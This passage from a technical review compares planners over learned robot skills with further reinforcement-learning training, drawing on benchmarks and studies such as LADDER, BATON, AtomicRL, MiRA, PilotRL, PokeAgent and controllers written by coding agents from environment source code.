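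That figure isn't a strict upper limit on what better planning could add. On two of the three parts of the benchmark, the robot with the perfect verifier had to repeat a failed subgoal until time ran out, so a better rule for when to try something else might have helped. With another VLA, Cosmos-3, VoLo succeeded in 25.6% of tasks and the perfect verifier in 22.2%. The difference could be due to chance, but it shows that knowing exactly which subgoals are complete doesn't guarantee a good decision about what to do next.

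Some execution failures happen because the VLA doesn't follow the planner's instructions. In the part of the benchmark with a Franka arm, the VLA sometimes picked up an object it had already placed correctly, although the planner had almost never told it to. When the VLA put an object in the wrong place, it had usually chosen the wrong container rather than missed the right one. Better hand movements alone would not fix these failures of steerability.

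### Motion primitives ahead of learned skills

GPT-Policy succeeded in 62.0% of tasks and PSP-Agent in 40.1%. Both beat every system with learned skills, including the one with correct subgoals and a perfect verifier.

GPT-Policy's lead may partly reflect its stronger model, since the other systems used Gemini 3.7 Flash. A stronger model can't explain PSP-Agent's lead over the VLA systems, because they all used the same one. Motion primitives can't fully explain that lead either, because CaP-X also had them and did no better than the VLA with a planner and verifier. TiPToP, which plans once and doesn't observe the scene again, did much worse. On five-subgoal tasks, its planner found no plan for 74% of the subgoals.

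PSP-Agent's tools check their own results and report what went wrong, for example that the gripper closed on nothing. The model can then try something different, such as gripping a bowl by its rim or pushing a pot that is too wide to hold. A VLA that receives the same instruction again may repeat the same movement. This difference is probably one reason retries helped PSP-Agent more, although *LADDER* did not test the tools' error reports separately.

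The systems without a VLA had an important advantage in simulation, where they received exact depth images and camera positions. A real robot has to estimate depth. PSP-Agent still came first on real robots with estimated depth:

| Real robot, tasks with several subgoals | VLA alone | VLA, planner and verifier | PSP-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm, 84 episodes per system | 1.2% | 31.0% | 76.2% |
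| Franka arm, 36 episodes per system | 5.6% | 58.3% | 75.0% |

The comparison on the Franka arm is less reliable. On one of the three tasks, PSP-Agent had twice as many steps per subgoal as the other systems. The published total also leaves out an earlier run of that task in which PSP-Agent failed all 12 attempts. Counting that run instead of the later one would lower PSP-Agent's overall rate to 67%, which is still above 58.3%. The tests on real robots did not include GPT-Policy.

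GPT-Policy also cost more, at about $4.02 per simulated episode in model fees, compared with $0.13 for PSP-Agent and less than $0.05 for the VLA with a planner and verifier. Each success cost $6.49 with GPT-Policy and $0.33 with PSP-Agent. The simulation paused while the models ran, so these results don't include the time GPT-Policy spent on its 40 to 70 model calls per episode.

All of *LADDER*'s tasks involve picking objects up and putting them down, which suits simple gripper movements. Opening a drawer or turning a stiff knob requires the robot to respond to resistance as it moves, so learned skills may have a larger advantage there.

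### When one skill leaves the next in trouble

The formula p^n also assumes that every skill starts from the kind of state in which its success rate was measured. In a chain, it starts wherever the previous skill ended. For two skills, a better formula is

P = p_1 · E_{s∼D_1}[ p_2(s) ]

D_1 is the distribution of states the first skill ends in when it succeeds, and p_2(s) is the chance that the second skill succeeds from state s.

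Suppose a robot grasps a mug 95% of the time and, from a good grip, hangs it on a hook 90% of the time. Separate tests would suggest that it completes both steps in 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, of attempts. If half of the successful grasps cover the handle, and the robot can hang the mug only 10% of the time from those, it completes both steps in 0.95 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 48%, of attempts. Testing each skill separately would miss this problem, and so would checking whether the robot is holding the mug.

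Xu, Shang and Ferrara (2026), in *Don't Drop the BATON*, argue that these boundaries are the main reason long robot tasks fail. They point out that the VLA π0.5 succeeds on 97% of attempts at the LIBERO benchmark's single tasks. On RoboMemArena, whose household tasks have three to nine stages, it completed 38.7% of stages and 21.5% of tasks. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the boundaries. Xu and colleagues also cite four studies that examine the boundaries more directly.

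The oldest of these papers is *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2021). They observed that chains fail when a skill starts from a state outside its training. Earlier researchers had trained each skill on a wider range of starting states, but that range keeps growing as more skills are added to the chain. Lee and colleagues instead trained each skill to end in a narrower range of states that the next skill could handle. Their method learned two furniture-assembly tasks on which earlier skill-chaining methods had failed.

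A skill can fail just because an earlier skill changed how the scene looks. *BOSS* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has learned to move an empty bowl into a cabinet. An earlier skill then puts a potato in the bowl. The potato doesn't block the movement, but the camera image no longer matches the training images, so the skill may fail.

Yang and colleagues made one such irrelevant change to each of 44 simulated tasks and tested four policies, including the VLA OpenVLA. Depending on the policy, success fell on 50% to 68% of the tasks. On those tasks, it fell by an average of 34% to 67% relative to its original level. Xu and colleagues quote the 34% to 67% range as the drop in the policies' success, but it covers only the tasks where success fell. Random variation alone could lower the measured success on as many as about half the tasks, so the average effect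 over all 44 was probably much smaller.

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues ran chains of three skills and compared each chain's success rate with the product of the three skills' separate success rates, which is the rate expected if the skills succeed or fail independently. Most chains fell well short of that rate. Changes in appearance can explain the shortfall, but the robot arm's position can't, because the arm returned to a neutral position after every skill.

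Training on more varied scenes improved only one of the four policies that Yang and colleagues tested. They replayed existing demonstrations in altered scenes, which increased the number of demonstrations from 2,000 to 57,000. On the changed tasks, the weakest policy improved from 25% to 31%, OpenVLA stayed at 54%, and the other two got worse. The added demonstrations repeated the same movements, so new demonstrations in which people start from awkward positions might still help.

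### Household skills tested alone and in sequence

The most direct comparison is by Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*. They trained skills based on π0.5 for a simulated home and tested each one from a saved moment in a human demonstration. They also had a planner run the same skills in sequence on ten household tasks, such as making popcorn or putting shoes on a rack.

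From the saved starting points, the robot picked up objects in 28 of 29 attempts, moved to the right place in 27 of 35, and opened doors in all 7. Across all the skills tested, it succeeded in 90 of 104 attempts (87%). When it ran the skills in sequence, it completed an average of only 19.5% of the steps in each task.

The independence formula helps estimate the size of this gap. If every step succeeded 87% of the time and the robot stopped at its first failure, it would complete an average of about 45% of the steps in tasks of these lengths. The real robot could retry and replan, so it should have done better. The estimate is rough because the tasks use the skills in different proportions from the tests and one person judged the robot's progress from videos. But the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the trouble came from the starting states.

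Rui and colleagues sorted 130 failed attempts from one round of the ten tasks by cause:

- 58 were failures of control, such as a grasp that didn't hold or a switch that didn't move.
- 37 happened because the robot couldn't see the target or went to the wrong object.
- 35 happened because the robot stopped too far away to use its arm.

Chains broke here more often because a skill ran out of time before reaching a state from which the next one could begin than because the system moved on too early. Moving on too early was the main problem in the *LADDER* systems without a verifier. The model that served as verifier also labelled the causes of failure. Two people who checked a sample agreed with 20 of its 21 judgements that an attempt had failed, but they did not check the causes.

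Rui and colleagues addressed the problem of distance by changing only the verifier's check on movement. The verifier had accepted a movement once the robot reached the right area, but they now required the target to be within arm's reach. The robot made 99 attempts to move into position instead of 74, and it solved one of the ten tasks instead of none. Under the original check, it had failed to turn on a radio because it was standing too far away. The robot tried each task only once, so the result shows that the stricter check can help, but not how often.

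### A grasp that uses the wrong fingers

In the *HANDFUL* experiments (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first skill can succeed and still make the second impossible. A four-fingered robot hand picks up a block and must then do something else without letting go, such as press a button or pull a drawer. Gripping the block firmly with all four fingers would be safest, but it would leave no finger free to press the button.

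Foong and colleagues trained nine grasping policies, each holding the block with a different combination of fingers or from a different angle. The reward favoured contact by the chosen fingers and penalised contact by the others. The nine policies succeeded about 95% of the time on average, with little difference between them. However, Xu and colleagues report that success on the second task ranged from 0% to 78% depending on the grasp. The first skill's success rate is therefore almost no help in choosing a grasp.

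Their remedy is to choose the grasp that works best for the second task. They start training on that task from all nine grasps, keep the six most successful after a first period of practice, then three, and finally one. This worked better than using a grasp trained only to be stable, but the whole procedure has to be repeated for each new second task. Crediting a skill for what happens afterwards, as SCALAR does in Craftax, has a similar drawback because it prepares the skill for the sequences used in training.

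### BATON's checks between skills

Xu and colleagues wanted a remedy that needs no retraining. In their system, BATON, a language model writes programs that move the arm through free space and call a VLA only when the robot has to handle an object. The VLA's weights never change. BATON keeps written notes on three kinds of transition:

- *Before the VLA starts*, a model looks through the camera on the robot's wrist and checks that the arm is in a suitable position. To open a drawer, the handle should be between the gripper's fingers.
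- *Between two skills*, it checks whether the first has left something that would disturb the second. If opening a door has left the wrist rotated, the program turns it back.
- *Before a skill with several possible methods*, it looks ahead in the plan and chooses a method whose result the next skill can use, such as a grasp that leaves enough room to put the object in a narrow space.

In terms of the two-skill formula, the first two checks move the robot to a state s where p_2(s) is high. Looking ahead changes D_1, the states where the first skill ends.

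BATON learns its notes by practising single stages first, then pairs and longer sequences. If a task has K independent stages that each take T attempts on average, a robot needs about K × T episodes to get each stage right separately, but about T^K to get them all right in the same episode. With T = 3 and K = 5, that is 15 episodes compared with 243. Practising this way also helps locate faults, because when two stages work alone but not together, the fault must lie in the transition between them.

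Xu and colleagues compared BATON with several other systems on the 26 RoboMemArena tasks. The closest comparison is Harness VLA. It uses the same VLA and language model as BATON and had the same 20 practice episodes per task, but it practises whole tasks and has no notes on transitions.

| System | Stages completed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 38.7% | 21.5% |
| Harness VLA | 37.9% | 23.1% |
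| Best earlier results | 63.9% | 46.1% |
| BATON | 82.9% | 63.5% |

Xu and colleagues report that BATON beat the best earlier results by 37.7% for tasks and 29.7% for stages. These are relative gains, equal to about 17 and 19 percentage points.

The results across tasks support their explanation. When the robot had to open and close drawers or microwaves to deal with hidden objects, BATON completed 50% of tasks and Harness VLA completed none. The gap was much smaller when the stages were only loosely connected, with BATON completing 87.5% and Harness VLA 75%. Removing any one of the three kinds of transition note lowered BATON's task success to about 38% on average. The two kinds that concern the boundary between skills mattered more than the check before the VLA starts.

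BATON also did best on a real robot, succeeding in 47.5% of 40 attempts, compared with 27.5% for Harness VLA and 7.5% for π0.5. Its lead over Harness VLA in this small test could be due to chance.

BATON had practised every tested task with the objects arranged differently, so its results aren't zero-shot in the sense used for most planners here.

These results also qualify the conclusion that physical execution is the main limit. BATON used the same VLA as Harness VLA, but raised task success from 23.1% to 63.5% by changing how the robot practised and the states from which the VLA started. *LADDER* records what happened to each object, such as a missed grasp, but not whether the arm began in an awkward position. Some of the failures it attributes to execution may therefore be boundary failures that a planner could prevent. Running *LADDER*'s perfect verifier with BATON's transition checks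 would show how many of them are.

### Web agents with correct plans

Software agents that use websites show a similar gap between planning and execution. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested language models on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding a shop's nearest branch and setting it as the home store. The study separated the plan from the clicks and typing needed to carry it out.

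To remove planning errors, the researchers gave the models plans based on steps that human experts had marked as essential, with about three subgoals per plan on average. GPT-5 nano, a small model, still completed every subgoal in 38.5% of the plans and succeeded in 36.4% of the tasks. If subgoals succeed independently and at the same rate, completing all three 38.5% of the time corresponds to a success rate of about 73% for each. Two other small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, succeeded in 29.2% and 17.3% of tasks with the same plans.

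Many of GPT-5 nano's errors came from misreading the page or failing to learn from the result of an action. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page. When it went directly to a web address, the page didn't exist 32% of the time. In 10.4% of failures, it repeated the same action more than three times.

The models' plans were reasonable but too detailed. When written in ordinary language, they missed only 4.2% of the steps in the human plans, but 29.4% of their steps matched nothing in those plans. Writing the plans in a formal planning language, which states what each step requires and changes, reduced the share of unmatched steps to 15.4%. These plans worked almost as well as the human ones.

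Aghzal and colleagues also let the models revise a failed plan once. Success improved substantially, even though the revised plans resembled the human ones less. By then, the models had seen how the website worked. The first plan may have been sensible but assumed a button or filter that the site didn't have.

These agents have no trained skills, since the same language model writes the plan and chooses each click. The study therefore gives no evidence about learned robot skills, though it supports the general point that a correct plan is not enough. It also used small, inexpensive models from 2025, and current leading models would probably carry out the same plans more reliably.

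### Failure types and remedies

Researchers have tested at least one remedy for each of these failures, with very uneven results:

| Failure | Typical symptom | Remedy tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction too long for the VLA | The robot leaves many of the named objects untouched | Give one subgoal at a time | Success in *LADDER* rose from 11.0% to 18.4% with a timer |
| Moving on too early | The robot starts the next subgoal after a failed attempt | Check the scene before moving on | This loss fell from 33% to 3.4% of subgoals, but task success rose only from 21.7% to 25.0% |
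| Errors in planning or tracking the scene | The robot keeps working on a finished subgoal, or skips an unfinished one | Supply correct subgoals and a perfect verifier | Success rose from 25.0% to 29.6% |
| Repeated physical failure | The robot keeps missing or dropping the same object until time runs out | Replace the VLA with tools that check and report their results | PSP-Agent succeeded in 40.1% of tasks |
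| Stopping out of reach | The robot can see the object but can't grasp it | Require the object to be within arm's reach | Rui and colleagues solved one task of ten instead of none |
| Changed appearance | A skill fails after an earlier one alters the scene in an irrelevant way | Train on almost 30 times as many demonstrations | One of the four policies tested by Yang and colleagues improved slightly |
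| Awkward position left by the previous skill | Two skills work alone but fail in sequence | Check and correct the starting position, and choose methods with the next skill in mind | BATON completed 63.5% of tasks with all its transition notes and about 38% without one kind |
| Grasp that blocks the next action | The robot holds the object securely but has no free finger | Choose the grasp by its success on the next task | Foong and colleagues did better than with a grasp trained only for stability |
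| Plan based on a wrong assumption | The agent looks for a page or button that doesn't exist | Revise the plan after seeing the website | Aghzal and colleagues found a substantial gain from one revision |

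## Experiments in which further training wins

Most of these remedies leave the robot's skills unchanged, but several recent experiments report large gains from further training on the kind of task the system will face. Some train the skills, some the planner, and some a single policy that does everything. Few include a planner over fixed skills for comparison, so they are stronger evidence of how much training can add than of which approach is better.

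### Training a robot's skills on whole chains

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AtomicRL*, trained the skills. They took the VLA π0.5, which had already learned from demonstrations, and trained it further by reinforcement learning in simulation. One of their tests was CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot arm has to complete five short tasks in a row. The robot trained in three simulated environments and took the test in a fourth. The benchmark sets the order of the tasks, so no planner is involved. Over 1,000 trials, the robot completed at least the following number of tasks before its first failure:

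| Training | 1 task | 2 tasks | 3 tasks | 4 tasks | 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 92.8% | 83.5% | 73.2% | 61.5% | 45.3% |
| Demonstrations, then PPO | 99.2% | 95.7% | 89.8% | 81.2% | 70.6% |
| Demonstrations, then AtomicRL | 99.4% | 97.0% | 92.6% | 87.3% | 80.1% |

Ordinary PPO added 25 percentage points to the success rate for full chains, and AtomicRL's improvements added another 9.5.

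Dividing each figure by the one before it gives the success rate on each task once all the earlier ones have succeeded. With demonstrations only, this rate falls from 93% on the first task to 74% on the fifth. If the rate had not fallen, the robot would have completed 69% of the chains instead of 45.3%. After AtomicRL, the rate falls only from 99% to 92%. AtomicRL therefore helped most late in the chain, where the robot must start from the state its earlier actions left.

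AtomicRL's main change is to the way PPO assigns blame. Suppose a robot opens a drawer correctly and then drops a block. If the only reward is for finishing the whole chain, PPO may also discourage the movements that opened the drawer. AtomicRL weakens this effect by adding a factor G to the advantage formula that SCALAR also uses:

Â_t = Σ_{ℓ≥0} (γλ)^ℓ · G_{t,ℓ} · δ_{t+ℓ}

G is 1 within a subtask. At the boundary between subtasks, it stays at 1 if the next subtask succeeds and falls to κ, which is less than 1, if the next subtask fails. With κ = 0.3, dropping the block counts against the drawer movements at 30% of the usual strength. On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long simulated tasks, this change alone raised success from 78.2% to 87.8% for a policy trained on fewer demonstrations than usual.

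Zabounidis and colleagues wanted later results to influence earlier skills so that each skill would leave a good state for the next. AtomicRL keeps this influence when the next subtask succeeds and keeps some of it when the subtask fails, because a bad state at the boundary between subtasks still lowers the network's estimate of future reward.

The gains carried over to a real robot on three tabletop tasks of four to six stages. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations of each task, built a simulated copy of the scene and ran the reinforcement learning there. In 75 attempts per method, the robot succeeded 36 times after training on demonstrations alone, 46 times after PPO and 52 times after AtomicRL. AtomicRL's lead over PPO could be due to chance, but its lead over demonstrations alone probably isn't.

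The experiments did not include a planner directing the original π0.5. A planner could not improve the order of tasks in CALVIN, but it could reposition the arm between them, as BATON does, so some of the improvement in the later tasks might be possible without changing the VLA's weights.

### Training and planning on websites

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) tests both further training and planning at run time on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of 165 tasks on websites such as GitLab, Reddit and an online shop. Its training method, MiRA, trains a single policy that chooses every click and keystroke. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gets no further training, writes the subgoals, which are used only to measure progress during training.

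A separate network P estimates how much of the task is complete, on a scale from 0 to 1. MiRA adds any change in this estimate to the ordinary reward r:

r' = r + α[P(s_{t+1}) − P(s_t)]

Here α sets the size of the bonus. Ignoring discounting, the bonuses over an episode add up to α times the difference between the final and initial estimates. The agent therefore earns no extra bonus by completing a step, undoing it and completing it again.

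| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), untrained | 6.4% |
| Gemma 3 after supervised training | 30.9% |
| Gemma 3 after an earlier reinforcement learning method, WebRL | 35.1% |
| Gemma 3 after MiRA | 43.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained | 23.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with subgoals at run time | 32.1% |

"Untrained" here means not trained for these websites. Two thirds of Gemma's improvement came from supervised training on examples, before any reinforcement learning. MiRA then added 12 percentage points. Without the progress bonus, success levelled off at about 35%, so the subgoals accounted for most of what reinforcement learning added.

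Before each action, Gemini reviewed which subgoals it had completed and which came next. This raised its success rate by 9 points without training, nearly as much as MiRA added to the supervised Gemma model. However, the two models are very different, and both date from 2025. A current general-purpose model would probably do much better without training, so the table doesn't show that a small trained model beats today's best untrained ones.

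Planning and training both reduced the most common failure, in which the agent gets stuck and repeats itself. The checklist cut the share of Gemini's attempts that ended this way from 48% to 40%, and MiRA cut Gemma's from about 33% to 21%. But the trained agent stopped on the wrong page more often. Wang, Gooding and colleagues suggest that the agent learns to stop before it is sure of the answer because training rewards successful endings so highly.

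### Training the planner and the executor together

*PilotRL* separates the effects of planning and training better, because it tests them on the same models. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had one language model write a plan, carry out the next step and revise the rest of the plan after seeing the result. They trained the model in both roles, first to follow plans written by a stronger model, then to write good plans itself, and finally to do both together.

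The training tasks came from four sets, including ALFWorld's household chores and the word game Wordle. The tests also covered two sets that were not part of the training, BabyAI and MAZE. These are the average scores for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, calculated from the published results:

| Method | Four familiar sets of tasks | Two new sets of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, untrained | 44.1 | 43.8 |
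| Planning, untrained | 50.6 | 47.9 |
| Reinforcement learning without a plan | 68.9 | 56.1 |
| PilotRL | 73.7 | 61.4 |

Planning without training improved on ReAct by about 6 points on the familiar tasks and 4 on the new ones. Reinforcement learning without a plan improved on ReAct by 25 and 12 points. Its lead over untrained planning was 18 points on the familiar tasks but only 8 on the new ones. PilotRL added another 5 points on both sets of tasks, although some of this may come from its extra rewards for writing and following plans.

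Lu and colleagues also trained a separate planner and executor from the same models. This pair averaged 65.7 over all six sets of tasks, compared with 69.6 for PilotRL. The separate models were not trained together, so they could not adapt to each other. A planner over fixed skills has a similar disadvantage, since the skills cannot adjust to its instructions.

A serious weakness of these scores is that the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, simulated the training environment, supplied the rewards and judged the final tests. The trained models may have learned to produce behaviour that DeepSeek-V3 scores highly, which would exaggerate their advantage over the untrained ones.

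The gains are also large when success is measured more objectively, at least on narrow tasks. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised one vision-language model's success rate from 13.5% to 80.4% in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and from 15.6% to 78.1% in FrozenLake, a small navigation game.

### Pokémon battles and the long game

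Pokémon has both short contests and a very long adventure, so it can test training and planning under different conditions. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with one track for the contests and another for the adventure. More than 100 teams took part.

In the battling track, two players choose moves at the same time without knowing everything about each other's teams. A battle lasts about 20 to 100 turns, each with around nine possible actions. Each of the organizers' reinforcement learning agents is a single policy trained on a large collection of battles. The organizers released 4 million battles reconstructed from human play and 18 million generated ones. The organizers' language-model agents had no such training, but they had a program that searched several moves ahead and, under one set of rules, almost unlimited time to choose moves.

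Specialist reinforcement learning and search methods far outperformed the language models. The organizers' strongest agents could compete with top human players but were not superhuman. Trial and error works well for battles because they are short, have a clear winner and take little compute to simulate.

The other track requires the agent to play Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym leader, which takes thousands of decisions. No language model made real progress without a harness, the software around the model that supplies tools and memory. The organizers' harness keeps a plan of the route, finds paths across the map and calls separate agents for battles and puzzles, none of which requires training on the game. With this harness, Gemini 3 Flash finished in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average. Average human players took 1 hour 22 minutes, and a top speedrunner took 18 minutes.

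The harness resembles a planner with hand-written skills, so its success supports the case for planning on long tasks, but it doesn't show that training would fail on such tasks. Karten and colleagues note that an earlier system, Puffer, completed Pokémon Red with reinforcement learning.

Newer language models are still well behind expert players. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 needed 160,021 frames of Pokémon Blue to earn the first badge, about four times the human record of 40,435. GPT-5.6 Sol needed 283,474, and Kimi K3 never earned the badge.

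### Controllers written from source code

A coding agent can sometimes do without either a skill library or reinforcement learning. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave Codex, running on GPT-6 Astra, an environment's source code and had it write a complete controller. Codex's programs choose every primitive action, unlike MaestroMotif's, which choose among trained skills. Codex could test and revise its programs over up to 1,600 episodes per task. The finished program ran without calling a language model.

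The controllers often follow simple rules. In one StarCraft battle, a long-range unit retreats when the nearest enemy swordsman comes within 2.8 map units, and attacks again once it has more room. The short-range units rank enemies by distance and health, so they tend to attack the same target without communicating.

The main experiment covered 16 tasks in four environments. The reinforcement learning column gives results for methods that learn without a model of the environment. Higher numbers are better throughout.

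| Environment, average of four tasks | Reinforcement learning | Coding agent without source code | Coding agent with source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft battles, win rate | 42.7% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Coordination among moving particles, return | −69.7 | −36.7 | −36.5 |
| MiniGrid navigation, success rate | 28.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Box2D landing and walking, return | 122.4 | 195.0 | 212.4 |

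The programs written with source code beat reinforcement learning on 15 of the 16 tasks. The exception was a battle of eight marines against nine, which the trained agents won 94.8% of the time and the programs 85.3%. The comparison slightly favours the coding agent because its scores come from the same tests used to select its best programs.

Some of the trained baselines were also weak. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never succeeded on a MiniGrid task that involves fetching a key and unlocking a door. DreamerV3, which learns a model of the environment, reached 80% success on that task and also beat the programs on both walking tasks.

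The coding agent had an even larger advantage in how little experience it needed. On the door task, it reached 80% success after 1,789 steps, while DreamerV3 needed 400,000. A physical robot making ten movements a second would take about three minutes to complete the first number of steps and eleven hours to complete the second. In a simulator as fast as Craftax, however, PPO can run 400,000 steps in little more than a second. Writing the programs cost an average of $0.91 per task in MiniGrid and $17.13 in StarCraft, so the coding agent may not be cheaper in a fast simulator, even though it needs fewer steps.

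### How much the source code helped

The coding agent did nearly as well without the source code. It still had a description of the task and could learn from its attempts. It again beat the reinforcement learning methods in the table on 15 of the 16 tasks. Reading the code gave better scores on eight tasks, worse on three and the same on five.

The agent may still have known the rules. All four environments are popular public benchmarks, so GPT-6 Astra had probably read about them, and perhaps read their code, during pretraining. An environment written after the model's training would be a better test.

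The source code mattered much more when the agent could not practise. In a simulated kitchen, Zhang, Cui and colleagues gave the agent recordings of earlier attempts and allowed no trials. On the set of recordings with few complete successes, programs written without the source code finished all four kitchen tasks in 3.0% of episodes, compared with 92.3% for programs written with it. The code showed exactly when each task counted as complete, so the agent could work out which recorded movements were useful.

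Controllers written from source code did worst where success depended on precise movement. In these tests, training could use only recordings. On simulated running and hopping robots, these controllers averaged 59.9, compared with 80.6 for the best learning method. On a robot hand that had to turn a pen, use a hammer or open a door, they averaged 17.4, compared with 34.8 for a network that only imitated the recordings. The source code contains the laws of motion, but a person or a language model can't easily turn them into a short set of rules for balancing or gripping.

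The programs could also depend on details of one task. The agent had written a program for battles of eight marines against nine, and had one chance to adapt it to other sizes without testing the result. The new program won 94.3% of battles of ten marines against eleven, 13.7% of those of five against six, and none of those of 27 against 30.

These results weaken the case for both reinforcement learning and learned skills in games with simple controls and well-known rules. They do little to weaken the case for learned skills in robotics, because the programs did badly at grasping and using tools. Zhang, Cui and colleagues did not test Craftax or NetHack. CODE-SHARP's language model already reads Craftax's source code, so a useful comparison would have a coding agent write the whole controller from the same code.

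### When training on the task is the better choice

Training by trial and error needs some early success. In StarCraft, when Zhang, Cui and colleagues removed the rewards for damaging and killing enemies and kept only those for the final outcome, the trained agents never won on any of the four maps. They had already been losing every battle on one map, but on another, where eight marines fight nine, their win rate fell from 94.8% to zero. The coding agent's win rate on that map fell from 85.3% to 55.7%, and it still won every battle on the other three.

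A sparse reward is much less of a problem when the policy starts from demonstrations. On LIBERO-Long, PPO reached 78.2% with a reward only for finishing the whole task, 80.2% with a reward for each subtask and 81.8% with a continuous measure of progress. The robot could already complete some tasks before reinforcement learning began, so it did not have to discover the whole sequence by chance. Designers should therefore consider how often the starting policy earns a reward as well as how many rewards the task contains.

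Training is also easier to justify for one task that the system will repeat many times. Even the fine-tuned agent in Craftax needed a reward and a training run for each task, whereas the work of building a skill library serves many tasks. PilotRL's smaller lead on unfamiliar tasks also supports this, although its training still helped there.

The consequences of a failed attempt can matter more than either of these. A Pokémon simulator can generate millions of battles, but a robot that fails may break a plate, and someone has to reset the scene. A simulated copy of the scene, as in *AtomicRL*, makes training practical for some robot tasks. It is less useful for a request the robot will receive only once, because building the copy and training in it would take far longer than the task.

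If the rules are readable and the controls are simple, it makes sense to have a coding agent write a controller before training anything. The case for a planner over existing skills is strongest when the rules are hidden, trials are expensive and the tasks keep changing, as with a robot working in other people's kitchens.
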